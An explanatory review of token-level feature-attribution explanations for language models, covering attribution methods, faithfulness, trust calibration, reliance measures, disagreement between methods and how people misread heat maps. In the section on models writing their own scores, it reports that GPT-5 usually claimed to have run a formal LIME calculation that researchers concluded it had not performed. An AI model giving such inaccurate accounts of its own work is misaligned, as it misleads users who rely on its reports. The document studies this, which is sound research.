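# Whether people can tell when feature-attribution explanations of language models are unreliable, and how well their trust is calibrated

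## What does a token-level explanation show, and what would well-placed trust in it be?

A feature-attribution explanation gives each part of a model's input a score for its contribution to one output. For a language model, the parts are tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model reads and writes. Software usually displays the scores as a heat map, which shows the original text with stronger colour behind the tokens that scored higher. Developers use these token-level explanations to look for faults in a model, and a product can show them beside a prediction to help users decide whether to accept it. But the scores may describe the model badly, and the heat map doesn't show the computation behind them. Researchers have therefore tested whether readers notice when an explanation is unreliable, and whether their trust rises and falls with its reliability.

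Most of the standard methods date from 2016 and 2017, when their inventors tried them mainly on classifiers, models that sort an input into one of a few categories. Suppose a sentiment classifier receives the review "Slow start, but a wonderful ending" and returns "positive" with a probability of 0.90. A heat map for that prediction might rest on these invented scores:

| Slow | start | but | a | wonderful | ending |
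|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.06 | −0.01 | +0.06 | 0.00 | +0.55 | +0.02 |

On screen, "wonderful" would have a deep green background and "Slow" a faint red one. According to *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022), researchers often take such scores to mean that changing a high-scoring token would alter the model's behaviour more than changing a low-scoring one. The sign gives the direction of the effect. The scores describe the model, not whether the review really is positive or whether "wonderful" is a good reason for calling it so. Readers can still misunderstand what the scores show about the model, because people misread the colours in systematic ways.

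### How the methods arrive at scores

The scores in the table come from leave-one-out, the simplest method, which deletes one word, runs the model again and records how far the output falls. Deleting "wonderful" lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.35, a score of 0.55. Deleting "Slow" raises it to 0.96, a score of −0.06. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) applied this method to networks trained on film reviews, with the log-probability of the correct label as the output. They used the negative scores to find words that misled the networks. For example, erasing "bonehead" helped their most accurate network classify "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" as strongly positive.

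Leave-one-out underestimates the importance of words that do the same job. If a review contains both "wonderful" and "superb", and either alone is enough for the model's prediction, deleting one changes nothing, so both score zero.

Gradient methods compute a slope instead of deleting words. The slope measures how much the output would change for a tiny change in the numbers that represent a word inside the model. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows how a slope can miss a feature that matters. For example, a function might rise from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stay level. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so the input scores zero, even though it accounts for the entire rise.

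Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a neutral baseline (for text, a representation of all zeros), moves in a straight line to the actual input and adds up the slopes along the way. The scores sum to the difference between the model's output for the text and its output for the baseline.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which also deletes words, but in random combinations. It records the model's output for each altered copy of the text, then fits a simple linear formula that predicts those outputs from which words are present. Copies closer to the original count for more in the fit. A word's score is its weight in the formula, and a cap on the number of words keeps the display short.

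*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. A word's exact SHAP score is the average change in the model's expected output when that word is added, taken over every possible order of adding the words. If either "wonderful" or "superb" alone raises the output from 0.50 to 0.90, and adding the other changes nothing, the word added first gets 0.40 and the other gets zero. Each therefore averages 0.20, whereas leave-one-out gave both zero. Because the number of orders grows very quickly with the length of the text, Lundberg and Lee also offer an approximation, Kernel SHAP, which is in effect LIME's regression with different weights on the damaged copies.

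These quantities differ, so two methods can each compute their own quantity correctly and still rank the words differently for the same prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues give a two-input example in which Integrated Gradients assigns all the credit to one input and the Shapley rule splits it evenly. They call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

### Faithful and plausible are different things

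In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) ask researchers to distinguish between how faithful an explanation is and how plausible it is. A faithful explanation accurately describes what the model used, while a plausible one looks convincing to a person.

To illustrate plausibility without faithfulness, they describe a hypothetical system whose heat maps are unrelated to the model's computation. The system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users would make better decisions because sensible-looking highlights would accompany the correct answers, even though every heat map would be a false account of how the model reached its answer. So an experiment in which explanations improve people's decisions does not establish that the explanations were faithful.

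Ribeiro and colleagues found the reverse case in a classifier they trained to separate newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with atheism or Christianity. These words are absurd reasons for classifying a post, but the explanation appears to describe the classifier accurately, since the classifier had learned a quirk of the collection. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

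A reader who sees only the odd heat map cannot draw that conclusion so easily, because either the model relied on an irrelevant word or the attribution method misreported what the model relied on. Sundararajan and colleagues write that they could think of no empirical test that distinguished a fault in the model from a fault in the attribution method, or either of these from side effects of altering the input. Ribeiro and colleagues could consult the training data, which most readers of a heat map don't have.

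Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness at all, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. In their view, human ratings measure plausibility, and tests of faithfulness should exclude human judgment. For example, researchers can remove the highest-scoring words and check that the output changes, or keep only those words and check that it stays the same. Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model loses some information and will fail on some input. The practical standard is whether an explanation is faithful enough for its use.

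If they are right, it is unreasonable to expect anyone to detect unfaithfulness by looking at a single heat map. But readers sometimes have other evidence, such as a second explanation that contradicts the first, or the chance to delete the supposedly decisive word and find that the prediction doesn't change.

### Trust in what?

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once deployed. A person looking at a heat map can also trust or distrust the explanation, and these three kinds of trust should not always rise and fall together. Suppose a classifier labels the review "They promised me a wonderful film. I want my money back." as positive. The heat map puts nearly all its colour on "wonderful", and deleting that word flips the prediction. Trust in the explanation should rise because the deletion test supports it,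 but trust in the prediction should fall because the explanation has exposed a bad reason for it. How far trust in the model should fall is less clear. One mistake reveals little about a thousand other reviews, while the same mistake in every review that mentions a promise would reveal a good deal. A questionnaire item such as "I trust the system" combines all three kinds of trust into one number.

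*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) considers trust in a model warranted, or well placed, if the model's trustworthiness causes it. In principle, one can test this by changing how trustworthy the model is and checking whether the person's trust changes too. The same test applies to explanations. If a faithful heat map is replaced with random colours and the reader trusts the explanation just as much, its faithfulness did not cause that trust.

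Warranted trust can still be too strong or too weak. Researchers use the term calibration for how well a person's trust matches the actual reliability of the thing trusted. The term has long been used in research on autopilots and industrial control systems, which Lee and See reviewed in *Trust in automation* (2004). They call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust, also known as under-trust. They also say trust should have resolution, meaning that differences in capability should lead to differences in trust. For example, someone who is 70% confident in every answer from a 70%-accurate model is perfectly calibrated on average but can't tell which answers to reject.

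For people who must decide case by case, resolution matters most. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) therefore distinguish calibrating trust from enhancing it in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, which studied income predictions from census tables rather than text. A display that makes people trust every prediction more also increases their trust in the wrong ones.

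### From trust to reliance

Trust is a state of mind; reliance is behaviour, namely following or overriding the model's advice. Lee and See place the two at different points of a chain. Beliefs about a system give rise to trust, which is an attitude, trust contributes to an intention, and the intention becomes an action if circumstances allow. An operator who trusts an automatic controller may still not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because the effort outweighs the benefit. In their formula, trust guides reliance without completely determining it. (Studies of explanations often probe the first link of the chain, by asking people how reliable they believe a prediction or a model to be.)

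What people report on a trust scale is weak evidence of what they will do with a particular piece of advice. In an experiment from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with their tendency to follow its recommendations, which corresponds to about 18% of the variation in that behaviour. Self-reported reliance correlated at only 0.26 with their use of the system's explanations.

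An advantage of behaviour is that researchers can score it against the truth. Over-reliance is following advice that is wrong, under-reliance is rejecting advice that is right, and both are best expressed as conditional rates. Suppose a model classifies 100 reviews and is right on 70. A user follows it on 63 of those 70 and on 18 of the 30 where it is wrong. Under-reliance is 7 out of 70, or 10%, and over-reliance is 18 out of 30, or 60%. The user agreed with the model on 81 reviews, but that total does not separate right advice from wrong. Another user could also agree 81 times by following 57 right answers and 24 wrong ones, with under-reliance of 19% and over-reliance of 80%. If each review is either positive or negative, the first user gets 75 correct answers and the second gets 63.

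Pooling results for right and wrong advice can mislead in real experiments too. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations in ordinary sentences raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. These gains don't show that participants got better at recognizing wrong advice, which they corrected 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance.

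### Why the user has to answer first

Even the conditional rates don't fully separate reliance from agreement. A user who had already decided that a review was positive before seeing the model return "positive" agrees with the model without having relied on it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) accounts for this by defining the level of reliance as the probability that a person adopts the model's answer given that it differs from their own. When the two answers match, reliance is undefined. To apply this definition, an experimenter has to record the person's own answer before showing them the model's.

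Suppose the first user above had done so:

| | Model right (70) | Model wrong (30) |
|---|---|---|
| Already had the model's answer and kept it | 50 | 12 |
| Had the other answer and switched to the model's | 13 | 6 |
| Had the other answer and kept it | 7 | 12 |

In 62 of the 81 agreements, the user had already chosen the same answer as the model before seeing its advice. The user's initial answer differed from the model's on 38 reviews, and the user switched to the model's answer on 19 of them, so reliance as Guo and colleagues define it is 50%. The over-reliance rate of 60% also overstates the model's influence, since 12 of the 18 wrong answers were mistakes the user had already made and the model failed to correct.

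*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed measures that use only the disputed cases, and *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) gives the formulas. Relative AI reliance is the share of a person's initial errors that the person corrects when the model is right, here 13 of 20, or 65%. Relative self-reliance is the share of initially correct answers that the person keeps when the model is wrong, here 12 of 18, or 67%. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the same scheme and notes that one cannot infer reliance when the first answer and the advice agree.

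Recording a first answer has become normal practice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 used the two-step procedure, but with no agreed way to score the results. Ten took the older view, in which a user who was wrong alone and stayed wrong with a wrong model counts as over-relying, and ten used the measures of Schemmer and colleagues, which exclude that case. A reported over-reliance rate is hard to interpret without knowing which convention was used. The results may also not reflect ordinary use, since people who must commit to an answer first probably think harder than they otherwise would.

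Guo and colleagues object more fundamentally that the usual definitions depend on hindsight. A person who follows a model that was very likely to be right is counted as over-relying if it happens to be wrong, even though following it was a good decision. They would compare the person with a rational decision-maker who has the same information, and divide any shortfall into the part due to following the model too often or too seldom overall and the part due to following it on the wrong occasions. In the table, the model was right in 20 of the 38 disputes and the user sided with it in 19. If the reviews contained enough evidence to settle every dispute, the user followed the model about as often as they should have, and the loss came from following it on the wrong occasions. A faithful heat map might help the user choose when to follow the model by showing when its answer depends too heavily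 on a particular word.

All these rates concern the prediction. A user can reject a wrong answer and still believe a false heat map, or accept a right answer that comes with a nonsensical explanation. Raees and Papangelis describe how Morrison and colleagues extended the scheme to cover such mismatches by recording separately whether the advice and the explanation were correct.

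## How often do explanations of the same prediction contradict each other?

Two heat maps of the same prediction often differ, and the implications depend on the cause. The maps may come from methods that measure different quantities, or from two runs of a method that uses random sampling. Someone may have slightly reworded the text between maps. If the model generates text, the maps may also explain different aspects of the output.

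Methods that measure different quantities can disagree even about which word matters most. Suppose a program rates complaints with the formula

max(terrible, awful) + 0.2 × slow

where each word counts as 1 if it appears and 0 if it doesn't. A complaint that contains all three words gets 1.2, and two of the methods described earlier divide the credit like this:

| | terrible | awful | slow |
|---|---|---|---|
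| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

"Terrible" and "awful" are redundant, like "wonderful" and "superb" in the earlier review, so leave-one-out scores both zero, while the Shapley value divides their shared effect between them. "Slow" adds 0.2 regardless of which other words are present, so it is the most important word by leave-one-out and the least important by Shapley value.

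The formula has no hidden parts, and both rows are correct by their own definitions. Leave-one-out is the better guide for someone who wants to know whether deleting "terrible" would lower the score. The Shapley values, which sum to 1.2, suit someone who wants to know how the score came about. A reader would go wrong by concluding from the zeros that the formula ignores "terrible" and "awful". (Integrated Gradients has no definite answer here. The two words stay tied all the way from the baseline to the input, and the slope of a maximum is undefined at a tie, so the scores depend on a convention in the software.)

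Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many such conflicts to five choices that users rarely see: what it means for a feature to be absent, what reference the input is compared with, which path leads from the reference to the input, which altered inputs count as nearby, and what quantity a method passes back through the network's layers. In their view, the question of which of two methods is correct is usually ill-posed. That holds when both methods compute what they claim to, which they don't always do.

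### How far apart the methods are

The standard measures of disagreement come from Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists, 24 of whom thought the raw scores of different methods could not be compared. Their main measures therefore use the size of the scores only to pick out the *k* features with the largest absolute scores in each explanation.

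- Feature agreement at *k* is the share of the top *k* features that the two explanations have in common.
- Rank agreement at *k* is the share that they have in common and place in the same position.
- Sign agreement at *k* is the share that they have in common and give the same sign.

Take two invented explanations of one complaint, with *k* = 4:

| Position | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
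| 1 | terrible (+) | terrible (+) |
| 2 | slow (+) | refund (+) |
| 3 | refund (+) | slow (−) |
| 4 | never (−) | waiter (+) |

Three of the four words appear in both lists, so feature agreement is 0.75. Only "terrible" has the same position in both, so rank agreement is 0.25. The signs match for "terrible" and "refund" but not for "slow", so sign agreement is 0.5.

Krishna and colleagues applied these measures to an LSTM that sorted AG News sentences into four topics. Transformers have since displaced LSTMs, which read one word at a time. They compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods, with *k* = 11, a quarter of the words in an average sentence. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, meaning that on average the two methods gave the same rank to about one word or fewer among their top 11.

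Rank agreement is a strict measure. If one method adds a new word at the top and otherwise repeats the other's order, feature agreement over the top 11 words is 0.91, but rank agreement is zero. For two random orderings of a 44-word sentence, the expected rank agreement is 0.02 and the expected feature agreement is 0.25. A rank agreement below 0.1 therefore means that the two methods put very few of their top words in the same position, but they may still pick many of the same words. Feature agreement reached 0.61 for one pair of gradient methods. Over whole sentences, LIME's rankings had correlations of 0.4 to 0.6 with those of other methods, and Kernel SHAP's had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

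Random sampling probably doesn't explain these gaps, because Krishna and colleagues either ran the sampling methods until more samples made no significant difference or used far more samples than earlier work recommended. Disagreement was milder on tables, including one with only seven features, and the team suggests it may grow with the number of features. On images, agreement depended on the size of the region scored. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored large patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

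### Favourite words and favourite positions

The AG News figures come from a kind of news classifier that few people would build today. More recently, *Explanation Bias is a Product* (Kamp, Bakker and Blok, 2025) used transformers to test whether attribution methods favour certain tokens or positions when neither should receive any credit. Such a bias would be harder to excuse as a cause of disagreement than a difference in definitions.

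The researchers trained two classifiers, BERT and its successor ModernBERT, on random strings of 20 tokens, such as full stops and commas. The labels were also random, so there was nothing to learn and the classifiers performed at chance. Across 1,000 test strings, an unbiased attribution method should give each of the 20 positions the highest score about equally often. They combined ten training runs of each classifier and measured the distance from that even spread on a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1 (the most bias).

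On the strings of full stops and commas, the plain gradient method had a position bias of 0.53 with BERT and 0.66 with ModernBERT, and with ModernBERT it strongly favoured the start of the string. LIME's position bias was 0.23 with BERT and 0.07 with ModernBERT. Integrated Gradients had little position bias, but with ModernBERT it favoured full stops over commas. ModernBERT, the newer classifier, had the lower position bias in 13 of 18 comparisons, but BERT had the lower bias towards particular tokens in 15 of 18.

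A network trained on noise may still depend on the first token, in which case a heat map that highlights that token would be accurate. Kamp and colleagues accept that their comparison with an even spread mixes the network's bias with the method's. But different methods gave different distributions for the same networks, and the networks alone cannot explain those differences.

They also found that the method that differed most from the others was usually the most biased. This was true of position bias in all six combinations of classifier and dataset, and of bias towards particular tokens in four of six. The result was not inevitable, because if most methods had favoured the first position, the unbiased one would have differed most. A reader with several heat maps therefore has a modest reason to suspect the one that differs most, but that one can still be correct. In the complaint example,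 leave-one-out would differ from several methods that split the credit between "terrible" and "awful", even though it correctly shows that deleting either word alone has no effect.

The same researchers then trained the classifiers to detect statements of cause and effect in real sentences. They joined three sentences of the same class into one text and used all six orders, so an unbiased method should have put its top word in each sentence position a third of the time. The classifiers now scored above 0.98 on F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, and the biases were much smaller. With BERT, the methods were slightly biased towards the last sentence, especially in texts without any causal statement. With ModernBERT and causal texts, the bias was 0.11 for a version of SHAP and 0.01 for LIME. The large biases on random strings therefore poorly predict the size of the biases on a task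 that the model has learned.

On the random strings, removing each method's top-ranked token, or keeping only that token, barely changed the output, because the networks had learned nothing useful from any token. These automatic tests therefore could not distinguish the plain gradient method from the others, even though it had the strongest bias.

### When a method contradicts itself

Two runs of LIME on the same text and model estimate the same quantity. If they produce different top words, at least one estimate is off, and different definitions of importance can't explain the disagreement. *BayLIME* (2020) explains that the runs differ because LIME randomly chooses which words to delete.

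Explanations of the same prediction can differ greatly. *S-LIME* (2021) used LIME 100 times to explain a single prediction on tabular medical records by a random forest, a collection of decision trees. LIME selected only three features consistently across the 100 runs. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) found similar instability on text. For IMDB film reviews, slight changes in the number of samples produced very different explanations when that number was below about 4,000, but the explanations were more stable with more samples.

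Taking more samples can therefore reduce this kind of disagreement, but every sample requires another run of the model, and *BayLIME* notes that these runs take up most of the time that LIME needs. A developer who wants quick explanations of a large model has an incentive to use few samples. Readers could detect the noise by generating the same heat map twice, unless the software fixes the random numbers in advance, which makes the two maps identical without making either more accurate.

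Explanations can also change when a model is retrained. For *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019), researchers trained the same text classifiers from 100 random starting points and found that a significant proportion of the explanations depended on the starting point. These explanations don't necessarily contradict each other, because retraining produces a different network, which may really use different words. If "terrible" and "awful" nearly always occur together in the training data, one network might come to rely on the first and another on the second. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, describe the ranking of two such features as a coin flip and propose averaging SHAP scores over several trained models. The average may be a stable description of what models trained on those data tend to use, but it may not show users what the particular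 model they have to judge uses.

Changes in an explanation after a small rewording are harder to interpret. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* measured LIME's ordinary noise, then searched for changes to a text that kept its meaning but altered its explanation by more than that noise would. It found some, and warns that someone could exploit this instability to produce misleading explanations on purpose. Although "a great film" and "a terrific film" mean almost the same thing to a person, a classifier may process them differently even when it returns the same label. In that case the new heat map is accurate and the instability is in the model. The search also targeted bad cases, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary rewording would change the map.

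### One method, several questions

Unlike a classifier, which has one output to explain, a language model writes an answer token by token, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that attribution scores for such a model have no fixed meaning until someone specifies the question they are meant to answer.

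Nguyen gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can be scored when explaining "noir", Integrated Gradients gives most of the credit to "Le chien est", the words the model has just generated, because they help to predict the next word. If only the prompt tokens can be scored, the credit goes mainly to "black". Both explanations are legitimate, even though they differ and come from the same method, model and sentence.

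An "attribution contract" specifies which number the method explains, what it holds fixed, which part of the output is the target, how the model generates text, and which features can receive a score. "Holding fixed" means that the words already written stay in the model's input but receive no share of the credit. Without such a contract, a reader can commit what Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. Suppose a model invents a fact while summarizing a document, and a heat map puts most of its colour on the summary's preceding words. The reader may conclude that the document had nothing to do with the error, but the map shows what helped to predict the next token. Finding out which passage of the document contributed to the error requires a map restricted to the document.

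To see how much these choices matter, Nguyen ran Integrated Gradients on 120 factual questions with OLMoE, a small open language model, and allowed answers of up to 16 tokens. When every token could receive attribution, 29% of the total went to the words the model had already generated, 25% to the question, 10% to the general instructions before the question, and 36% to formatting markers. Restricting the scores to the prompt changed the ranking of the prompt tokens. The old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.63, and on average 56% of the top five tokens stayed the same.

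Whether the explanation was for a token's probability or for the logarithm of that probability had an effect of similar size. The two attribution rankings had a correlation of only 0.47, although a probability and its logarithm always rise and fall together. Integrated Gradients adds up slopes along a path, and the slope of a probability equals the slope of its logarithm multiplied by the probability. Explaining the probability therefore gives more weight to the parts of the path where the token is more likely. Few readers of a heat map would know which version they were looking at, or that it mattered.

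These figures come from one attribution method, one main model and short answers. Some of the reordering may also be numerical error. OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, and the selection can change abruptly as the input moves along the path. When Nguyen let the selection change, the sum of the scores differed from the change in output by a median of 47%, even with 200 steps along the path. The rankings were still informative. In a deletion test, they beat random orderings for 91% of the tokens Nguyen tried to explain.

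### When the model writes the scores

Chatbot users can skip attribution methods and ask the model which words mattered. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) tested such answers on entity resolution, the task of deciding whether two records describe the same thing, such as whether two shop listings are for the same camera. They gave ten sets of records to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Each model had to return a decision, a score for every field or every word, and an edited pair of records that would reverse the decision.

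The scores depended heavily on the wording of the request. The researchers compared a plain prompt, a prompt with ten worked examples and a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, with the randomness of the models' output set to the minimum. They used Kendall's tau to measure agreement between the resulting rankings of fields, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. Tau was often between 0 and 0.5 for Claude and Llama, and averaged about 0.6 for GPT-5. Scores for whole fields were also often almost unrelated to the average scores of the words in those fields. A user could conclude from one answer that the model name had determined the prediction and from another that the price had.

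A new prompt is a new input, so it could change how the model reaches its decision. The deletion tests are stronger evidence against the scores. Teofili and colleagues removed the highest-scoring features step by step and tracked how quickly F1 fell. They summarized each test as an area under the curve, which is lower when the top-ranked features mattered more. The area was between 0.13 and 0.32 for the models' own scores and below 0.1 for two conventional methods, which alter the records and rerun the model. The comparison somewhat favours the conventional methods, because they find important features in much the same way as the test does. Even so, a user who relies on the models' own scores to see what the decision depended on will often be looking at the wrong features.

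Under the plain and step-by-step prompts, the scores for Claude were also much less faithful when the decision was wrong, which is when a user most needs them. The size of this gap is hard to interpret because the test tracks accuracy, and removing words from a record can turn a wrong decision into a right one. The worked examples removed most of the gap, and the other two models had hardly any.

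The researchers also asked each model how it had arrived at its scores, and analysed 20 answers from each. Claude's answers described a simple rule for comparing the records field by field, and said that it had not run LIME in full. GPT-5's answers usually claimed that it had done a formal LIME calculation, with formulas, although several called the numbers "illustrative placeholders". Llama's described different procedures for different records. Teofili and colleagues conclude that none of the models had used a formal attribution method. A reader who knows LIME might wrongly find GPT-5's account the most reassuring.

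### What the impossibility theorems prove

Even if a user settles on one method and one question and removes all the sampling noise, the scores may still fail to reveal how the model would behave if the input changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved this, with a main result that covers methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores sum to the difference in output between the input and the baseline. It is linear if, when one model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, the scores for the first model are the sums of the scores for the other two.

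An attribution score that satisfies completeness can fail to show whether increasing a feature further would raise or lower the model's output. If a model has one feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, completeness requires the feature's score to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0. Suppose model A's output rises steadily from 0 to 1, while model B's rises from 0 to 2 as the feature reaches 0.8, then falls to 1 as the feature reaches 1. The feature's score is +1 in both models, but if these trends continue, increasing the feature further will raise A's output and lower B's. Linearity extends the problem to models with many features, because adding a bump that is zero at the baseline and at the input changes a model's behavior near the input without changing the scores.

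The theorem states that, if the class of possible models is flexible enough, no rule for inferring this kind of behaviour from the scores can guarantee better results than random guessing. Neural networks easily meet this condition. Bilodeau and colleagues extend the result to practical tasks, such as checking whether a model relies on an irrelevant feature or advising a person what to change to get a different decision.

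This is a worst-case result. It shows that every rule fails on some models, but it doesn't give the share of trained networks on which a rule would fail. The paper's experiments used tables and images, so the share for text is an open question. The scores do reveal the behaviour of a linear model, because its slope is the same everywhere, and the plain gradient by definition gives the effect of vanishingly small changes. The theorem also restricts only people who have nothing but the scores. Someone who can run the model can make the change they care about and see what happens, which Bilodeau and colleagues recommend once the user has defined the task precisely. The theorem also requires the explanation method to be complete, and Nguyen points out that Integrated Gradients was not complete on OLMoE, so the result does not apply there.

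The theorem concerns what a reader can infer from the scores of one method, so Sarpong and Commey are wrong to cite it as proof that disagreement between methods is mathematically unavoidable. Even if two methods agreed on every word of a text, the reader might still not know what the model would do if "terrible" were changed to "disappointing".

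## Do readers take from a heat map what it says?

Readers can come away from an accurate heat map with a false belief about the model, because they have to judge each word's importance by its shade of colour. Suppose "fun" and "delightful" have the same score and therefore the same shade of red. A reader who concludes that "delightful" mattered more to the model has misread the map. Schuff and colleagues ran three experiments in 2022 to find out which features of a text cause such errors.

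For the first, the researchers recruited 50 crowdworkers and showed each of them the same 150 short English sentences from online reviews. Darker red behind a word supposedly meant that the word had mattered more to a model judging the sentence's sentiment, but there was no model. The researchers assigned the scores at random for each worker, so a word that was deep red for one could be nearly white for another. The workers rated one word per sentence from 1 to 7 for how important they thought it was to the supposed model, which gave 7,500 ratings.

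### Equal colours, unequal ratings

Schuff and colleagues looked for differences in ratings between words of the same shade, because there is no correct rating for a given shade of red. They fitted a generalized additive mixed model, which treats each rating as the sum of several curves, including one each for colour, word length and sentence length. The model also allows for personal habits, such as giving high ratings to everything. The curve for word length shows how ratings change with length when the other factors stay the same. If workers had relied on colour alone, every curve except the one for colour would have been flat.

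Colour had by far the largest effect, and darker words got higher ratings across nearly the whole range. But ratings also varied with five other factors. The researchers checked these effects in two further studies. One used German sentences, 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking model, again with random scores. The other returned to English reviews with 60 new workers and used Integrated Gradients to score the words for a real sentiment classifier.

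| Factor | Effect on ratings in the first study | Found in the German study? | Found with Integrated Gradients? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | Rise up to about 8 letters, then fall | Yes, but level off at about 15 letters | Yes |
| Sentence length | Lower in longer sentences | Yes | No |
| Order of presentation | Higher for sentences shown later | Yes, but level off about halfway | No |
| Sentiment of the word | Higher for strongly positive or negative words | Not tested | No |
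| Rank of the word's colour in its sentence | Higher if the other words are paler | No | Yes |

Word length is the only distortion that appeared in all three studies. The researchers suggest that a longer word looks more important because it has a larger patch of colour behind it, though this doesn't explain the fall after eight letters in the first study. The gaps in the last column are weaker evidence than they look, because those workers divided their time among three kinds of display. The ordinary heat map received only 3,000 ratings, so the study could easily have missed a small effect.

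All five effects were small compared with that of colour. The F statistic, which measures the strength of the evidence for an effect, not its size, was 729 for colour and between 1.6 and 4.4 for the others. The German study, which also found effects of capital letters, word position and grammatical role, gives a better idea of size. At the same shade, readers rated a word in full capitals about one point higher than a lower-case word, with a wide margin of error, and a word with a capital first letter about a quarter of a point higher. They rated a time expression such as "today" about one point higher than a punctuation mark. One point on the seven-point scale is enough to reverse the order of two words with similar scores, but not to make a pale word look like the main reason for a prediction.

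The effects of sentence length and colour rank suggest that people judge a shade against the other shades in view. One worker gave "Best" a 2 because other words in the sentence were a deeper red. Judging shades this way makes sense when a tool stretches the colours of each text to fill the whole range, because shades can then be compared only within that text. In this experiment, however, a given shade stood for the same score in every sentence. Order probably matters for a related reason. The workers may have rated cautiously at first to leave room for more extreme sentences, then relaxed. A developer who has looked at ten heat maps may therefore read the same shade differently from one who has looked at a hundred.

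Another likely cause of the sentiment effect is that people who were asked what mattered to the model partly answered what would matter to them. Schuff and colleagues call this belief bias. One worker gave a red full stop only a 3, explaining that it was unclear why a full stop would be important. Readers who mark down every implausible word will tend to overlook faults like that of the newsgroup classifier, which relied on "Posting" and "Host", and developers often consult heat maps to find such faults. The worker's rating could still be defended, since someone who doubts the heat map has reason to fall back on what a sensible classifier would probably use.

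### Why the scores were random

Real attributions would have made these effects very hard to separate. A sentiment classifier tends to give high scores to emotional words, so if readers rate "wonderful" highly, the cause could be its colour or its meaning. Random scores put every shade on every kind of word, including deep red on full stops and near-white on "amazing", so the statistical model can estimate each influence separately. They also keep the faults of any particular attribution method out of the results.

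Because the colours were random, the workers saw many combinations of word and colour that real tools seldom produce. When a real heat map gives "wonderful" its darkest colour, belief bias and the colour both suggest that the word is important, so the bias exaggerates a correct impression. Belief bias should do the most harm when the model has used something odd. Random maps contain far more odd highlights than real ones, so they may overstate how often the bias misleads people in practice. They might also have encouraged it, if the colours made so little sense that workers relied on their own judgement instead. However, at least one worker accepted a deep red "it" and worked out how the model must be processing the sentence. The Integrated Gradients study found some distortion with real scores too. None of the three studies asked workers to make a decision, so they don't show whether misreading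 a word's importance would lead someone to accept a wrong prediction.

### Bars and corrected colours

The workers in the Integrated Gradients study saw 50 sentences as ordinary heat maps, 50 with bars and 50 with adjusted colours. The bar display gave each word a bar in a separate strip, on a fixed scale from 0 to 1, so a long word got no more ink than a short one with the same score. The effect of word length disappeared, and its curve was almost perfectly flat. The researchers had also expected the fixed scale to stop people judging each word against the rest of the sentence, but the effect of colour rank remained.

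The colour correction uses the statistical model from the first study to predict how people will misread each word's shade. It predicts the rating that the shade will receive on that word in its sentence, and the rating that the same shade would receive in a fixed reference setting, chosen because it yields a middling prediction. The procedure makes the word slightly paler if the first rating is higher and slightly darker if it is lower. It goes through all the words many times, because changing one shade alters the colour ranks of the others. In the phrase "many thanks 2scompany ...", it made "thanks" paler and the rest darker.

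With corrected colours, ratings no longer changed with the order of presentation. Schuff and colleagues count this as a success, but order had no significant effect on the ordinary heat maps in that study either, so there may have been little to remove. The correction also replaced the word-length effect with a different one that was just as strong, and raised ratings overall by about 0.7 of a point. It can also give two words with equal scores different colours, which is a drawback for inspecting models. Neither display removed most of the other distortions.

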